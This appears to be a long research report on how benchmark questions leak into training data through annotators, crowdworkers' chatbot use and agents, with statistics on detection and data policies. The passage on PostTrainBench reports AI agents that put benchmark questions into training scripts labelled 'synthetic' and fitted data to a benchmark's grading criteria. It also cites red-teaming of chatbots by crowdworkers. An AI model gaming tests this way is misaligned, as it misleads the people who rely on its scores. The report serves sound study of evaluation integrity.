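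The 2.8-point loss is much smaller than the losses on OpenBookQA. One likely reason is that these contractors judged answers instead of writing questions, and a choice between two answers shows less of a person's style than their writing does. The test prompts also came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

A slight bias toward familiar answers wouldn't have changed which model won, though, because the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Such a bias could matter more on a leaderboard where two models are nearly tied. The second group also came from the same vendors as the first, and the two groups may have had tastes in common that a lawyer or nurse using the model would not share.

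Overlap could be more serious in safety testing. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study, describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make a chatbot produce harmful output. During each conversation, they chose the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic used the choices from attacks on one model to train a second model to score harmfulness, then used the scores to make safer chatbots. Crowdworkers from the same pool then attacked those chatbots to measure their safety.

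About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. If many of them relied on the same few tricks, the safer chatbots had been trained against those tricks and might have done worse against someone using new ones. The researchers checked whether especially prolific or skilled attackers had distorted the comparison between models, and found that the main results held. That check doesn't show whether the chatbots would have resisted attackers who had contributed nothing to their training.

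### Prompts that people submit again

There is much less evidence about people who resubmit whole prompts. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a single template to write many attacks. Anthropic recruited most of its crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid those workers $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so faster writers earned more per hour. The *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of training examples, includes 3,684 submissions from a contributor who gave passages of text as prompts and their continuations as answers, instead of asking questions. In both cases people repeated a format within one project, rather than carrying a test question into another.

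Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a first-person account, describes conditions that could encourage annotators to reuse each other's problems. Mathematicians on the platform write problems for a model to solve, and they earn nothing for a problem that the model solves quickly. About half of their assigned tasks are reviews of other people's prompts, which pay half the advertised rate of $50 an hour. Reviewers therefore see problems that a model has already failed to solve, and could spend an unpaid hour trying to write one of their own. The writer doesn't report anyone reusing a colleague's problem.

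The most precise figures on repeated prompts come from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyses 197,217 single-message conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates eliminated an average of 20.14% of the prompts. Some of these repeats may occur because the site sends each prompt to two models, which can belong to the same developer. That can't explain why 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

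The researchers also tested how much such prompts could help a developer. They trained three versions of a model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, these versions beat a rival model in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The improvement didn't extend to MMLU, though a model can become better at conversation without learning more facts.

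These counts track repeated prompts without identifying who wrote them. The same person may have asked again, or thousands of people may have tried a popular puzzle, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

### Two simulated companies

Bansal and Maini argue that annotators who have written training examples may favour, even unintentionally, a model trained on those examples when they later judge its answers for a leaderboard such as SEAL.

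They simulated this with two companies that each sell training data and rank models. GPT-4o played all the annotators at Company Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all those at Company Beta. Bansal and Maini chose them because they had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, which they took to mean that the two companies' experts were about equally competent. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each company answered the same 10,000 instructions.
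2. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers (Model A) and another on Beta's (Model B).
3. Both models responded to 805 queries from another dataset, AlpacaEval.
4. Each company judged every pair of responses and chose the better one.

They then converted the votes into Elo ratings, a points system from chess in which a larger gap between two players' ratings means the higher-rated player should win more often.

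| Judge | Votes for Model A | Votes for Model B | Elo of Model A | Elo of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Alpha) | 407 (50.68%) | 396 (49.32%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Beta) | 314 (39.10%) | 489 (60.90%) | 959 | 1040 |

Each judge gave more votes to the model trained on its own answers than the other judge did. To express this as a percentage, Bansal and Maini take the votes that a model received from its own company, subtract those it received from the other company, and divide by the sum of the two:

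- GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.90%
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.51%

Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges are biased, and that the difference between the percentages may reflect differences in how the judges evaluate. However, the two percentages express the same finding. Both have a numerator of 93, and the numerators are necessarily the same because each judge cast 803 votes, so every extra vote that GPT-4o gave to Model A is one it didn't give to Model B. The percentages differ only because Model B received more votes overall.

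The judges disagree, and a gap of 93 votes is too large to be chance, but this doesn't show which judge is biased. If a thousand ordinary users had compared the same responses and split evenly between the models, GPT-4o's verdict would have been about right, and only Claude would have favoured its own student. If the users had instead preferred Model B 61% of the time, Claude would have been right and GPT-4o biased. Both judges could also be biased. On its own, GPT-4o's result of 407 to 396 is indistinguishable from a tie.

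The Elo ratings add no evidence, because they are calculated from the same votes. Model B's 81-point lead corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons, which is the share of Claude's votes that it received. But the ratings make the practical stakes easier to see, because each model's rating changes by 44 points depending on who judges, and Bansal and Maini note that people publicly boast about leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena.

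Using language models as annotators probably exaggerates the effect. In the simulation, a company acts like one person who answered 10,000 instructions in a consistent style and then judged every response. A real vendor employs many people, whose individual tastes partly cancel out. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Shared instructions could make those tastes more alike, as Parmar and colleagues found for question wording, but the simulated annotators had no style guide.

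In the simulation, annotators passed a preference for certain kinds of answers to the model, not the test questions themselves. The training instructions and the test queries came from different datasets, and Bansal and Maini deliberately assumed that both companies kept their tests secret and acted in good faith. A vendor could therefore have this problem even if it protected every question on its leaderboard.

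### Larger experiments with other judges

In a larger experiment with three judges, *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends heavily on which two judges are compared. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the results. Their bias score is the average of the same two percentages that Bansal and Maini calculate, so the experiments are easy to compare. Bansal and Maini's average is 11.7%.

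On AlpacaEval 2.0, which also has 805 queries, the scores were:

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama apparently rate similar answers highly, so it makes little difference which one wrote the training data and which one judged. The same might be true of two vendors that recruit similar people and give them similar guidelines. Both judges might favour a style that users dislike, so a low score doesn't mean they are fair.

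The score also depends on how the student model learns from an annotator. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges and Mistral as the student, the average score over two tests was 23.6% when Mistral learned from complete answers, but 5.2% when it first trained on human-written examples and then learned from the judges' choices between pairs of answers. This result fits the small effect that OpenAI found among its labelers. It suggests that a vendor should worry more about people who write answers for training and later judge a leaderboard than about people who only rate.

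Li and colleagues found that much of the bias came from superficial features. They had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style while keeping the meaning, which cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, but a BERT model trained to tell which of three students wrote a response was right 82.4% of the time. A human judge might likewise favour a familiar style without knowing why.

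Human ratings can supply the neutral reference that Bansal and Maini's experiment lacks. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses the average rating from three trained people as the reference for measuring language models' bias towards their own answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses a cheaper reference, the average score that models from other families give to the same answers. This reference works less well if all the models share a bias that doctors don't have.

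In one test, Li and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 disagreed with people on comparisons involving models trained on its outputs. GPT-4's mistakes favoured those models by 17.8 points. The figure fell to 7.3 when the researchers used a separate set of examples to correct GPT-4's scores. Some of the original bias may have nothing to do with training, because any language model might overrate the same answers, and the researchers didn't run an unrelated judge on them for comparison.

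## Surveys and field studies of crowdworkers who use language models

Estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models vary widely by platform and task. Two studies in 2023 asked workers to summarise medical research and put the share at between a third and nearly half. In a 2025 opinion survey, the share was 8% on one platform and 84% on another. All these figures come from academic tasks. Vendors have caught and dismissed contractors for using models on paid post-training work, but the public accounts of those cases don't include a rate.

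The share of workers who use models is at most an upper limit on leaks through chatbots like Bruno's, because a chatbot can't pass on a test question it was never exposed to.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to condense abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into about 100 words. They paid $1 per summary and expected each to take about four minutes. Around the start of June 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

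The researchers had human-written summaries of the same 16 abstracts from an earlier project, collected before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier on 128 of those summaries and the original abstracts, plus 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The classifier distinguished human from ChatGPT text with 99% accuracy on examples held back from training. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

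The study's estimate of 33–46% comes from applying two probability thresholds to this classifier's results. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more than 50% likely to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as more than 98% likely. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly lie between 20% and 61%.

The researchers describe their method as a combination of text classification and keystroke records, but they used the keystrokes only to check the classifier's labels afterwards. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. They pasted something into the other 41, but often this was phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone was weak evidence that a summary was machine-written. The researchers therefore looked for pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, which suggests that the text came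 from somewhere else. They found 13, and the classifier labelled 10 of them as machine-written.

Both checks support the classifier, but five typed summaries are a very small test. Even a classifier that wrongly flags 20% of human summaries would have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the five.

### Requests and hurdles on Prolific

Four to six weeks later, Veselovsky and Ribeiro repeated the task on Prolific, a platform geared to academic research, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). The results cover 161 workers, but the methods section gives 168 summaries, and the main text doesn't explain the difference. Three ways of estimating language model use from the classifier's probabilities gave results from 33.3% to 35.4%. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries that contained pasted text and 9% of the rest.

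The researchers then tried to prevent the practice. They divided 720 workers at random into nine groups, which combined three kinds of instruction with three versions of the page:

- *Instruction:* no mention of models, a direct request not to use them, or an indirect request to summarise "in your own words".
- *Page:* the ordinary text, the text as an image, or the ordinary text with copying and pasting disabled.

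An estimated 27.6% of workers used a model when there were no restrictions. This fell to 15.9% when workers were directly asked not to use one and were shown the text as an image. Across the whole experiment, the direct request, the image and the block on pasting each reduced use by more than chance would explain. The indirect request reduced it by only 2%, which could be due to chance.

Summaries that the classifier flagged were more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity against 27.1% for the others. They also kept more of the abstract's important keywords (40.1% against 31.2%), which earlier research had linked to higher quality ratings. A reviewer who judges each submission separately may therefore prefer the machine-written ones without noticing how similar they are. One drawback of the direct request was that workers who received it kept fewer keywords, perhaps because they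 had become wary of lifting phrases from the abstract.

### Why admissions and detectors disagree

After the task, Veselovsky and Ribeiro asked the 720 workers whether they had used ChatGPT for it. They also checked for two strict signs of use: implausibly fast work and text from ChatGPT's web page left in the pasted summary. Only 11 of the 31 workers who showed these signs admitted using ChatGPT, as did 31 of the other 689. In all, 42 workers admitted using it, or about 6%, far below the classifier's estimates.

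Workers who fear losing a payment have good reason to deny using a language model. Some people admitted using one even though their work lacked the strict signs, which suggests that those signs miss some use. A worker who edits a draft carefully leaves few of them.

Surveys often ask workers about their general habits rather than about a particular submission. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, twice surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker about their use of generative AI. Reported use did not change between the two surveys, but it was much higher on Mechanical Turk than on the other platforms. Survey answers about working habits can differ from a detector's result on one submission without either being wrong. Someone who uses ChatGPT for half of her tasks would truthfully say that she uses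 it, but a detector would find nothing in the tasks she did without it.

Question wording may also explain two very different results from surveys on Prolific. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a major platform reported using language models for open-ended survey questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 150 Prolific participants whether they had used a language model in the survey they were finishing. All 150 said no, though the researchers suspected that five had.

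### Measurements since 2025

Xu and Malkin's survey about drones and privacy ran in July and August 2025 and recorded every copy and paste. The researchers suspected a participant of using a language model if the participant copied a question and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using a model.

| Platform and version | Participants | Suspected of using a model |
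|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, with pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The Prolific rows differ by only a few people, so neither the longer survey nor the request had a demonstrable effect. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but organised fraud may explain part of it. About 41% of participants in the first Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

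Disabling paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced model use, from 83.7% to 27.5%, without improving the answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because once paste was disabled the researchers could no longer count pastes and had to estimate model use by inspecting the answers. In the paste-disabled group, 29.4% of participants gave unusable replies, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policies, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

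Use on Prolific did not necessarily fall between 2023 and 2025, even though the estimates dropped from a third to 8%, because the tasks were different. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot does well, whereas people can say what they think about drones in a sentence. Xu and Malkin also told participants in advance that they would record their typing, and their detection rules would miss someone who photographed the page and used a chatbot for only one or two answers.

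The participants' answers show how much model-written text converges. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did. Ana's and Bruno's prompts could come to resemble each other in the same way.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* is the source of the often cited 45% figure for Prolific. Xu and Malkin point out that this is the share of participants who copied or pasted text, so it is an upper bound on language model use. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares seven surveys from before and after 2022, which gives it a better control. Older answers flagged as AI-generated are almost certainly false positives, since ChatGPT did not yet exist for most of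 that period. The share of flagged answers was significantly higher in the newer surveys.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had used crowdworkers to collect free text, and 44 of those had noticed model-written answers. The 44 are researchers, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers used a model. Of the 100, 58 had collected data to evaluate models' outputs and 38 to train models, so their projects resemble commercial labeling more closely than opinion surveys do.

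Some of the suspect text stayed in the data. Of the 44 researchers who noticed it, 57% excluded such answers, but 27% kept them with a label and 14% kept them without any special treatment. (Some researchers gave more than one answer.)

### Agents that complete whole tasks

A browser agent can open a web page, read the questions and fill in the answers without a person copying anything. Xu and Malkin found no sign of agents among their participants in 2025, so in February 2026 they ran three commercial agents on their own survey. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. When the prompt was simply to fill out the ordinary survey, Claude completed it in 5 of 10 attempts and Perplexity in all 10.

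When asked for answers written without AI, Claude refused to complete the survey all 30 times, while Perplexity completed it 7 times. Disabling paste stopped Perplexity, which pastes its answers, but did not stop Claude. Most agents that finished also disclosed that they were AI when asked. These refusals offer limited protection because a worker could instruct an agent to lie, and agents have changed quickly since February.

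The number of AI agents already answering surveys is disputed. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Even the flagged answers looked more like the work of conventional scripts than of language models. CloudResearch, another supplier of survey participants, estimates that agents make up less than 0.1% of its traffic.

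Both companies profit from the belief that their participants are human. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the ten-platform study, employs two of its authors and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, objected that outsiders can't test the detector. The study recruited people with high approval ratings, who may cheat less than people with new accounts.

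*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures than the Prolific study. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took the same tests in person. The two studies may have used different platforms and tests, and a script or a person with a chatbot might also fail a test meant for agents. Detector error could also explain some of the gap.

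### What a detector's flag is worth

Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes how Prolific compared seven detection methods on 125 people and 125 surveys completed by agents. One was reCAPTCHA, a service that scores how likely a visitor is to be human. It caught 96% of the agents and passed 93% of the people, which sounds reliable. But its value depends on how common agents are. Among 1,000 respondents, it would perform as follows:

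| | If 1% are agents | If 15% are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | about 10 of 10 | 144 of 150 |
| People flagged by mistake | about 69 of 990 | about 60 of 850 |
| Flags that are correct | 12% | 71% |

When 1% of respondents are agents, the detector flags 7.9% of all respondents. A researcher who rejected everyone flagged would refuse payment to about seven people for every agent, and one who reported the flagged share as the prevalence of AI would overstate it almost eightfold.

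This reasoning lowers the seven-platform study's lowest figure proportionally much more than its highest. If the tests caught every agent and honest people failed 2.4% of the time online, as they did in person, the lowest failure rate, 6%, would mean that about 4% were agents, and the highest, 41%, would mean that about 40% were.

Prolific's own agent check made no mistakes in Gordon's test. Prolific also has a separate check for people who paste in AI-written answers. It advertises that this check's flags are correct 98.7% of the time and that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of authentic answers. The 98.7% figure can hold only where AI-written answers are common enough. If a model had written 10 of 1,000 answers and the check caught all ten, it would also flag about six authentic ones, and only 63% of its flags would be correct. Prolific's "100% Human Guarantee" doesn't cover studies that use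 only this check, because the check isn't designed to detect agents.

Detecting AI use from the text alone is harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* notes that text detectors were designed for long passages, while survey answers are short and often fragmentary. It finds that patterns across all of a person's answers also reveal AI use. A vendor could look for similar patterns in the work of a contractor who has submitted hundreds of prompts, though they would be less clear if the contractor used a model only occasionally.

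*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who often use chatbots for writing or editing accurately recognise AI-generated articles, whereas most others do not. An article gives a human reviewer much more text to judge than a two-sentence prompt or a line in a rubric.

Fast work is a commonly cited but uncertain sign of model use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use cited unusually fast work as a sign. The summarising experiment is consistent with this, as workers who admitted using ChatGPT took 21.9% less time than the others. In the drone survey, however, suspected users took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6), though the difference could be due to chance.

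### Pay, time and language

Workers paid a fixed fee per task earn more per hour if they finish sooner. A Mechanical Turk worker paid $1 for a summary that took four minutes earned the equivalent of $15 an hour. Someone who could produce one in a minute with ChatGPT would earn $60 an hour while tasks were available. The slower times in the drone survey suggest that some people may use a model to save effort rather than time, or wrongly expect it to save time.

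Hourly pay removes part of this incentive, but a time limit can restore it. The communications specialist in bianet's *Humans in the machine* also lost pay for any task that exceeded the time limit. She doesn't say that she used a model, but a quick chatbot draft could determine whether a contractor in her position gets paid for an hour's work.

Workers also use language models for help with language. CloudResearch notes that someone with limited English can now submit fluent, relevant answers. Xu and Malkin also cite interviews with 17 participants in online studies, who used models to polish their answers rather than write them.

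The risk of contamination depends partly on whether a worker uses a chatbot to polish text or to create it. If Bruno thinks of a scenario himself and asks a chatbot to correct his grammar, it is unlikely to add a test question. If he asks it for ten scenarios, the content comes from the model and may include test questions. Most of the prevalence figures combine the two uses, because a pasted paragraph looks the same either way.

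### Contractors on training projects

Evidence about post-training work consists of reports on particular projects, the earliest of which concerns Scale AI. Futurism reports that internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* describe "spam" from contributors to a project for training Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included GPT-generated text, gibberish and wrong information.

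For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers hired annotators to choose the better of two AI-written research plans, and told them that their choices would help improve language models. During a pilot, one annotator was caught using a language model. The researchers then added warnings and hid instructions in white text, which a chatbot would read if an annotator copied the whole task into it. They also had the annotation service enforce a strict ban on using language models. When an annotator lets a model choose, the model's preferences enter the data, which is the kind of bias that Li and colleagues measured with automatic judges.

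The most recent account is Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked through Mercor, and obtained internal documents. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor shared what appeared to be their termination letter. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models on projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

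One of the documents tells reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other detector, because they are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make the next attempt harder to spot.

A contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which is compatible with almost any rate. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so catching just 1% would mean catching more than a hundred people. The number of dismissals also includes only people whom reviewers noticed.

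The academic figures can't show how often expert contractors use language models, because contractors work under different conditions, which could make them more or less likely to use one. A model can save much more time on an expert task that takes several hours than on a four-minute summary. But contractors have a well-paid job to lose, and reviewers read their work. Some projects also pay only for problems that a model fails to solve, and a chatbot may be poor at inventing those.

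Vendors are better placed than outside researchers to measure how often contractors use chatbots. Futurism reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and a vendor could compare such records with a random sample of submissions. It could also have some contractors work in a supervised session without a chatbot and check whether their writing changes. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in detection tools, but its statement doesn't give their error rate or the number of people it has removed.

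## Tests of whether language-model drafts carry benchmark questions

A contractor who drafts with a chatbot can carry test questions from a benchmark the chatbot has learned into a draft, or from a private test into a conversation that the provider may train on. Researchers have studied both routes, but mostly with datasets that developers generated on purpose rather than with contractors' submissions.

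### Benchmark questions in model-written training data

The most cited measurement comes from Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They searched several training sets for reworded problems from HumanEval, OpenAI's benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. One was CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. For each HumanEval problem, the researchers used embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to find the closest item in CodeAlpaca. GPT-4 then judged 21 of the 164 pairs (12.8%) to be the same problem.

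That percentage is a share of the test, not of the training data. The matches involve at most 21 of CodeAlpaca's 20,000 items, or about 0.1%, so a client who read a random hundred would probably see none of them. The search checked only the closest item for each problem, so it may have missed some duplicates. GPT-4 may also have flagged some pairs that were not duplicates. It was almost perfect in the researchers' accuracy check, but the unrelated pairs in that check were random, which made them much easier to reject than the close neighbours it had to judge in CodeAlpaca.

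One of the matches asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, a standard beginner's exercise that a model could easily produce without having seen HumanEval. Yang and colleagues found more HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, than in CodeAlpaca (31 of the 164), though the sample had 25 times as many items. They did not compare CodeAlpaca with 20,000 exercises written by people from the same instructions. Their result shows that the training set contained test problems, but not that the model had memorized them from the test.

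Coincidence is a weaker explanation in subjects with more possible questions. In WizardLM-Evol-Instruct, a general set of 143,000 model-written items, the same method found rewordings of only 0.5% of the questions in MMLU. There are far more ways to write a dispute between a landlord and a tenant than a short programming exercise. If a contractor's draft had the same landlord, motive and phone as Ana's private prompt, it would be hard to believe that they matched by chance.

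Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 13B on a reworded copy of the MMLU test, which raised its score from 54.8 to 85.9. In their accuracy checks, a search for shared runs of ten words detected none of the rewordings. This was an extreme case, because the model trained only on the reworded test and went through it sixteen times.

In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at Cohere, an AI developer, followed up this work and found that most HumanEval problems closely resembled something in evol-instruct, another model-written dataset. When they added evol-instruct to the training data of one of Cohere's models, its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, a similar benchmark, but didn't change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems. These results are consistent with evol-instruct teaching HumanEval-like problems and little else. But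 LBPP is harder, so a real improvement at easy programming might not show up there. Matton and colleagues leave open whether evol-instruct contains leaked problems or simply covers most of the short exercises anyone could think of.

Matton and colleagues came close to studying how annotators carry test questions into training data when they commissioned the LBPP benchmark. The annotators, all experienced in competitive programming, could use websites and language models for inspiration but could not copy from them. Reviewers rejected about a third of the suggested problems because they were unoriginal, too easy or unclear. Matton and colleagues don't report how many of the unoriginal problems came from a language model.

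*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), which describes using language models to rewrite web pages as training text, reports a more reassuring result. In the worst configuration, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%) shared a run of ten words with a benchmark item. This is lower than 12.8% mostly because the two percentages have different denominators; CodeAlpaca's matches also make up only about 0.1% of its items. The ten-word check also misses rewordings. In addition, rewriting a given page requires less recall from memory than inventing ten scenarios from scratch, as Bruno's chatbot has to do.

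### What models repeat when they invent questions

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested memory more directly in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They had open models write questions without giving them a topic, then looked for the closest item in the models' public post-training data. Many of the questions were nearly identical to training items. One was an arithmetic problem with the same numbers and correct answer as the original, but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but 0.70 for similarity of characters, below the usual 0.9 threshold for a copy. The researchers estimate that text matching undercounts such repetition at least tenfold.

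A test question in one model's post-training data can therefore come out again when someone asks that model for new questions. Training items were more likely to reappear if the model had also seen similar ones earlier in training. Popular benchmarks fit that description. Matton and colleagues, for example, found every HumanEval prompt at least 43 times on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. However, Barbero and colleagues started the conversation in a way that closed chatbots don't normally allow. Contractors also usually name a topic and a format, and nobody has measured how often such requests bring back a test question.

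An AI agent with access to files or the web can look up a benchmark instead of recalling it from memory. *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes agents whose task was to post-train a model. Some wrote benchmark questions into their scripts and labelled them "synthetic" examples. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded a public training set that contained problems derived from HumanEval. Kimi K2.5 read the files of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extracted its themes and grading criteria, and wrote training data to match them. Copying should be less common when a contractor asks an agent for original prompts, because the agent hasn't been asked to raise a benchmark score. But it could still find a public dataset and borrow from it without the contractor knowing.

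### Unrelated answers from a contaminated model

A chatbot's answers might pass on some benchmark knowledge even when neither the questions nor the answers resemble the test. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The teachers then answered 3,000 unrelated general-knowledge questions, and the researchers trained four student models on those answers. The students' average score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test, rose from 26.25% to 31.06%. The smallest student gained 5.05 points, but it did not improve when trained on answers from a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA.

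GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 5.05 points is only ten more correct answers. Most of the results come from a single training run. The students started at about the level of guessing on these four-option questions.

The same student gained more on ARC-Challenge, a school science test with over a thousand questions. Its score rose from 50% to 57.25%, compared with 49.23% after learning from the uncontaminated teacher. But the teacher in that experiment had trained only on ARC's practice questions, so the student may have learned a skill rather than leaked answers. An earlier paper from the same group, *Data Laundering* (2024), used a similar method, with medical exam and reading comprehension questions as the unrelated material.

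In the 2026 experiments, each student also came from the same model family as its teacher. A contractor's chatbot and the client's model often come from different companies, and the effect may be weaker or absent in those cases. If it does occur, a vendor couldn't filter it out by comparing submissions with the test, because nothing in them would match it.

### Private test questions in chatbot conversations

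Contractors have ordinary reasons to paste a test question into a chatbot. Ana, for example, might want to know whether a model fails her landlord prompt or whether the wording is clear. Researchers also paste test questions into chatbots when they evaluate a model through its website, and they publish what they did.

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) estimated how much test material had reached OpenAI through researchers' evaluations of its models. They searched for papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found 255, of which 212 were relevant. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on data sent through the API, so they counted only the 90 papers that had used the website. They took the number of items from each paper or its code, and assumed that the researchers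 had used the whole dataset if the paper didn't mention a sample. If several papers used the same dataset, they counted only the largest amount. The total was 4,714,753 items from 263 datasets.

About 5.6% of these items, or roughly 264,000, came from sets that the papers identified as test or development data. Most of the rest came from datasets that the papers treated as a whole, and these can include both training and test items.

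The count also doesn't show how much of the exposed data OpenAI trained on. OpenAI's policy said that it "may" use conversations, and a company can discard or filter most of what it collects. Users could opt out, although the reviewers found no sign that any of the researchers had. Balloccu and colleagues didn't test whether the models had learned the items, and many of the datasets were already on the web, so a model could have learned them there. But the count omits unpublished experiments and data sent through the API before March 2023, while OpenAI's policy still allowed training on it.

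The most interesting items for studying how people carry test questions into training data come from custom datasets that researchers made for one paper and never released. Such a dataset resembles a holdout set, and the researchers may have shared it only with ChatGPT. If later models did unusually well on its questions, the web would be an unlikely explanation.

Matton and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions pasted in by users may become training items when developers have people annotate samples of real use. As evidence, they gave a commercial system HumanEval prompts with part of the instructions missing, and it still returned the benchmark's exact solution. But HumanEval is widely copied on GitHub, so the system could have learned the solution without users pasting in the questions.

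### Current terms for chatbot data

The type of account mainly determines whether a provider may train on a pasted question. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI trains on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and opting out affects only new conversations. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that users of its consumer products can choose whether their conversations are used for training, with an exception for conversations flagged for safety review.

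| Account | May the provider train on conversations? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | No, unless the user saves it as a regular chat |
| ChatGPT business plans and OpenAI's API | Not by default, but the organisation can opt in |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it; flagged conversations can also train safety models |

A contractor who uses a personal ChatGPT account and has never changed its settings could expose a private test by pasting its questions into ChatGPT. OpenAI may also send portions of users' content to outside companies for data annotation, so an annotator at one vendor could, in principle, see a question that another vendor's contractor had pasted.

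Anthropic's exception matters for safety tests. A request to read a tenant's messages in secret might well trigger a safety review. Anthropic could then use the conversation to train the models its Safeguards team uses to enforce its rules, even if Ana had not allowed training. That wouldn't necessarily change how Claude answers the prompt, but it could affect a test of the whole product, including its filters. If Ana does allow training, Anthropic keeps the data for five years, long enough to span several generations of models.

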